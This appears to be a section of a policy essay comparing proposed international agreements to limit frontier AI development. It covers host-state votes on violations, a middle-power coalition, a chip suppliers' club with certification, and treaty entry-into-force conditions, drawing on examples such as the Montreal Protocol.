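Host states could help judge accusations of cheating if they had votes on the agreement's council. Suppose the council consisted of the United States, China, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, that an accused member could not vote, and that a finding needed three of the other four. China would have to persuade two of the three hosts that the United States had cheated, and the United States would need the same support for a finding against China. China would object that all three hosts are American allies, and would probably want Brazil or Malaysia in place of one. Still, a host that withheld supplies after such a vote would be carrying out a collective decision, which is easier to defend at home and abroad than acting alone.

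Scher and colleagues also mention a more drastic role for hosts, though they leave it out of their draft. The superpowers could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, where other members could confiscate or destroy it if its owner's government withdrew from the agreement. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* mentions the related idea of putting American data centres somewhere easy to attack. Either arrangement would make withdrawal less attractive, but the host would have to accept becoming a target, and Iran has already struck data centres in the Gulf.

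### A coalition of middle powers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an agreement that could start without either superpower. It argues that a middle power that does nothing is left with a "Vassal's Wager", in which it allies itself with a superpower and hopes that its ally will build superintelligence without a fatal accident and then respect its sovereignty. The paper concludes that most middle powers would do better to deter everyone, including their allies, from building superintelligence.

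Members would accept verification rules like those of Scher and colleagues and put pressure on everyone else to accept them. They would have three main instruments:

- export controls on AI hardware and software, and restrictions on buying AI services from non-members
- penalties that increase with the danger of a non-member's AI research, from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation
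- a right to use force in self-defence in extreme cases, on the argument that some AI research is as threatening as an armed attack.

The agreement would set out in advance the red lines and the penalty for crossing each one, and all members would act at the same time. Each host would then be less tempted to wait for another to go first. Another benefit expected in the proposal is that joint action would spread retaliation across the members. That seems optimistic, since a penalised state can still single out one member for retaliation, as China did with the Netherlands over Nexperia.

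The right of self-defence is the least convincing instrument. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter allows self-defence if "an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far it allows a state to strike first. Even if the legal argument were sound, few governments would believe that a group of middle powers would attack data centres in the United States or China.

No penalties would apply until the signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. A government could therefore sign early without confronting a superpower alone. According to the proposal, the coalition would then grow because trade restrictions make membership more valuable as more countries join. Eventually each superpower could badly damage the other by joining first.

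China might be more likely than the United States to join. It is behind in AI, so it would lose less from a halt, and an alliance with the customers and suppliers of Taiwan and the Netherlands would leave the United States in a difficult position. But Washington would then see a coalition of its own allies backed by China, and might resist it more strongly.

### Dependence on American technology and protection

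Most of the obvious members depend on the United States, the country they would be trying to restrain. Japan, South Korea and much of Europe rely on American troops, and nearly all of the members' economies rely on American software and chips. The United States could offer them separate deals, such as tariff relief or a defence guarantee for whichever left first.

Governments also have more immediate concerns. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together, but Bhandari observed the following month that countries had been too busy responding to American tariffs to think much about new trade arrangements. If so, an agreement that could end in the economic isolation of the United States will have to wait even longer than ordinary trade cooperation.

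Chatham House offers some evidence on the other side, noting that economic groups have survived the loss of an important member. After Trump withdrew the United States from a planned Pacific trade agreement in 2017, the remaining eleven countries concluded one without it. But those countries were not trying to punish the United States for leaving.

The middle powers' industries give them some protection against American punishment. Forethought thinks they would find it very hard to catch up with the United States in frontier AI, and recommends that they build up factories, robots, batteries and chipmaking instead, because powerful AI makes these industries more valuable. If the United States punished Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands together, it would lose goods that its own AI companies need. But this protects the hosts only while they stay together, and the coalition would find it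 hard to impose heavy penalties on a member that had left and just regained American favour.

How much a government fears superintelligence also matters. If it believes the best it can expect is to become a vassal, tariff relief is a weak inducement. The Stanford memo found that many governments still regard AI's largest dangers as remote, so the coalition would first have to convince them otherwise.

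The proposal acknowledges that it could fail because of timing. If a superpower thinks superintelligence is close and would bring total victory, it may accept even complete isolation for a while. The coalition's economic penalties would therefore work best years before the danger became obvious, but coalition members would be least willing to pay for them then.

### A suppliers' club that exchanges chips for safeguards

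*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would reward good regulation with access to chips. A state could import the most advanced chips only if an international AI agency had certified its rules for frontier developers. These rules might require companies to assess the risks of a large training run beforehand, protect their models from theft, report on the use of data centres and share the results of safety tests. A company that refused to comply would not be allowed to build up a large stock of chips.

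Chipmaking states would therefore put pressure on importing governments, which would put pressure on companies. Belfield would build the system in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity and an entry in a registry.
2. Suppliers record every change of custody, and auditors check chips at random.
3. Chipmakers add hardware features that help with monitoring.
4. The agreement becomes a means of reinforcing the agency's safeguards.

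Belfield's proposal is milder than the other designs and does not call for a halt to frontier AI. He eventually wants a joint project of the United States and its allies to do the largest training runs. Agreements with adversaries would be the project's final phase. His proposed agency could grow out of an existing network of government AI safety institutes, which included Japan, South Korea and Singapore when he wrote. China would be outside the agency, at least at first.

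The club would also have to decide whether the United States qualified for a certificate. Belfield built partly on a 2023 American executive order that required developers to report large training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. If the agency found American rules inadequate, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to deny chips and machines to the United States, which designs most of the chips. If the agency made an exception, other members could reasonably ask for exceptions too.

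Trager and colleagues proposed a variant called jurisdictional certification in 2023. An international organisation would examine a state's AI laws and how well the state enforces them, then certify the state as a whole instead of individual companies or models. Certified states would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified states, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those states. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so each new member would add to the pressure on uncertified states.

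Aviation has a similar system, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other governments supervise their airlines to international standards. If a government fails, its airlines cannot start new routes to the United States. Malaysia failed in 2019 and regained its rating in 2022 after improving its supervision. The UAE spent two years on an international watch list for weak controls on money laundering, and tightened its rules to get off the list in 2024. Both governments evidently respond when a bad rating threatens their business.

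The import ban would be much harder to enforce than the chip ban, because a customs officer can recognise an H100 but can't tell by inspecting a car whether a forbidden model helped design it.

### Whether excluded states would build their own supply chain

A club that denies chips to outsiders gives them a reason to make their own. Nuclear trade shows how this happens and how long it can take. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and supplier countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India then built reactors on its own, using a Canadian-derived design. Its programme was slow and its reactors were small, and in 2008 the suppliers gave it an exemption. Pakistan went faster with the help of centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

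Chips should be harder to replicate than dual-use nuclear goods. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone outside a coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

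MIRI's reply depends on China having joined the agreement, but Belfield's club would begin without China, and denying it more chips would encourage it to make more of its own. Whether this would make the club fail depends on how much compute a dangerous training run needs. On the assumptions used earlier, the chips in the lower estimate of Huawei's 2026 output could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under three weeks. Belfield expected extra regulatory scrutiny to begin at that level, but also projected that the largest runs could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which would take the same chips about a century.

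A suppliers' club could therefore keep China well behind the largest projects for years, but it could not keep China below a fixed limit near today's scale. If the aim is to stop anyone from passing such a limit, the club has to offer China a certificate on terms China would accept. Otherwise, China could avoid the safeguards by using chips from its own factories.

### Who has to join each agreement

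The table separates three things that an agreement might achieve at different times. Its entries follow from each design's rules and from the host states' positions described earlier.

| Design | To track new chips | To cover existing data centres | To make penalties credible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US-Chinese coalition | The United States, China, South Korea and Taiwan, plus any other state that packages AI chips | Every state with a cluster above the size limit | The two superpowers, for penalties against others; chip hosts as well, for penalties against a superpower |
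| Middle-power coalition | Taiwan and South Korea for most chips; the United States and China for chips they make at home | The United States and China, which have most of the capacity | States with 20% of output and population under the proposed rule; in practice also the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea |
| Suppliers' club | All states that make or package AI chips, including China | Every state with enough chips already, whether or not it wants more | Suppliers that outsiders cannot replace, and that the United States does not overrule |
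| Jurisdictional certification | The same states as for the suppliers' club | The same states as for the suppliers' club | The suppliers, plus large importers such as the EU |

Only the US-Chinese coalition includes the owners of most existing chips from the start. The other designs would have to begin with new chips and would gain influence over existing data centres only as the owners of those centres needed replacement chips, which might take several years.

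### When an agreement takes effect

A treaty normally binds nobody until it meets the conditions its drafters set for entry into force. Demanding conditions protect early members from acting alone but let a few governments block the agreement.

| Agreement | Condition for entry into force | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NPT (1968) | The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and any 40 others | In force in 1970 |
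| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | Eleven states with at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals | In force in 1989 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Any 65 states | In force in 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All 44 states on a list | Not in force |
| Middle-power coalition | 20% of world output and 20% of world population | Proposal |
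| Draft by Scher and colleagues | None stated | Proposal |

The test-ban treaty's list contains the 44 states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The negotiators wanted to ensure that every state capable of building a bomb joined. But requiring all 44 to ratify gave each a veto over the treaty's entry into force, including India, which objected to the condition and never signed. At the end of 2023, nine had no ratification in force, among them the United States, China and Russia, which had withdrawn its ratification that year.

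A long list of required ratifications can block an agreement even when each state is likely to ratify. If each of 44 states ratifies with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that all 44 ratify is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. With three states, it is about 86%. An AI agreement that required ratification by every country with a large data centre would probably never take effect.

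The Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect without ratification by any particular state, and this put pressure on the United States. The Senate approved it in April 1997, days before it was due to take effect. Supporters had warned that if the United States stayed outside, its chemical companies would face trade restrictions and it would have no say in setting up the organisation that would implement the treaty. The United States had helped to lead the negotiations, so the case is only partly encouraging for a coalition acting against its wishes. It does suggest that a superpower finds a treaty harder to ignore when the treaty will go ahead without it.

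The middle-power coalition's 20% rule has a different fault, which is that it measures output and population rather than control over the chip supply. On rough 2025 figures, France, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Mexico, Brazil, India and Indonesia have about 22% of world output and 29% of the population. They could bring the agreement into force without the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, but their export controls would hardly affect the chip supply. Those four chip hosts could do severe damage to a violator, but they have only about 7% of output and under 3% of the population, so they could not bring the agreement into force alone.

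The Montreal Protocol's condition is a better model because it was based on the chemicals the protocol was meant to control. An AI agreement could take effect once its members accounted for, for example, all production of the most advanced lithography machines and 90% of high-bandwidth memory production and AI chip packaging. The 90% figure would prevent one small packager from blocking the agreement, though under a strict compute threshold members would need to bring in the remaining 10% soon afterwards.

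Duties could also start at different times. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those with more than 10,000 within the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. Fewer hosts have large sites than small ones, so the first stage could begin with relatively few members. But owners of small clusters would know the schedule and have time to hide their clusters.

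### How the Montreal Protocol attracted members

The Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries that did not join, and later to stop exporting the chemicals to them. The restrictions also covered products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing both suppliers and customers.

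In 1990 members also agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of compliance. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Because the threat and the payment came close together, it is hard to know how much each contributed. Every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol by 2009.

The Montreal Protocol let members trade normally with a non-party if they decided that it was complying fully and it had supplied data to show this. Taiwan could not join, but it phased out ozone-depleting chemicals on the protocol's schedule, partly to protect its exports. A similar clause would be particularly useful in an AI agreement, because members could recognise Taiwan's chip records and export controls without requiring China to accept Taiwan's signature.

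The protocol also shows the limits of import bans. Members considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a controlled solvent. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. Goods made with the help of a forbidden AI model would be at least as hard to identify, so jurisdictional certification should probably rely on chip exports and AI services, which are easier to trace to a provider.

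Trade restrictions work slowly if they depend only on the number of members. Suppose 100 countries trade equally with one another. Restrictions between members and outsiders cost a country $10 million a year for each trading partner affected, and complying with the agreement costs $300 million. With *m* members, an outsider loses 10*m* million dollars. If it joins, it loses 10(99 − *m*) million dollars in trade with the remaining outsiders and pays the $300 million. Joining is cheaper only once there are 65 members. A fund that covers the cost of compliance reduces this threshold to 50.

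Now suppose that three members make all the AI chips and withhold only chips from outsiders, and that access to chips is worth $500 million a year to each outsider. Joining is worthwhile as soon as those three have joined, because a country that stays out loses $500 million to avoid a cost of $300 million. An agreement should therefore begin with narrow restrictions on chips and add wider trade restrictions once most countries have joined. The middle-power proposal would start with broader controls, including on AI services, which make early membership more expensive.

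Complying with the Montreal Protocol also cost less than complying with a training ban would, because some of the companies that made the old chemicals could sell the replacements. A developer that has to stop frontier training has nothing equivalent to sell, so its government will expect more compensation.

### Matching the agreement to the host

A suppliers' club suits the sole suppliers best. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea can set conditions that customers have to take seriously, and they are few enough to negotiate the details together. They should bring in Japan early, because its companies could otherwise take some of the business the others turned away. A short list of named founders is reasonable here, since an agreement without these states would have little effect on the chip supply. Taiwan would need the kind of separate recognition that the Montreal Protocol allowed.

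Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf states need an agreement that each can join at any time. None of them is important enough to justify letting it block the agreement from taking effect, but each one that stays outside gives barred customers a place to get computing power. Certification fits these states well because a host would get access to new chips once it met the standard, without waiting for its competitors to join, and would lose that access if its inspections or customer records fell short.

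The two parts could belong to one agreement, with chip suppliers as founders and data-centre hosts joining by certification. The founders would also need certification, because South Korea and Japan have large data centres. If the agreement exempted them, a developer refused computing capacity in Johor could rent it in Osaka.

A US-Chinese coalition would be better than the club at dealing with a host that already had all the chips it wanted. Such a host could go without new chips for several years, but few governments could resist joint pressure from the US and China for that long. In enforcing the agreement against a superpower, the suppliers would be more useful than the data-centre hosts, provided the agreement gave them a vote on violations and protected them when they acted on the result.
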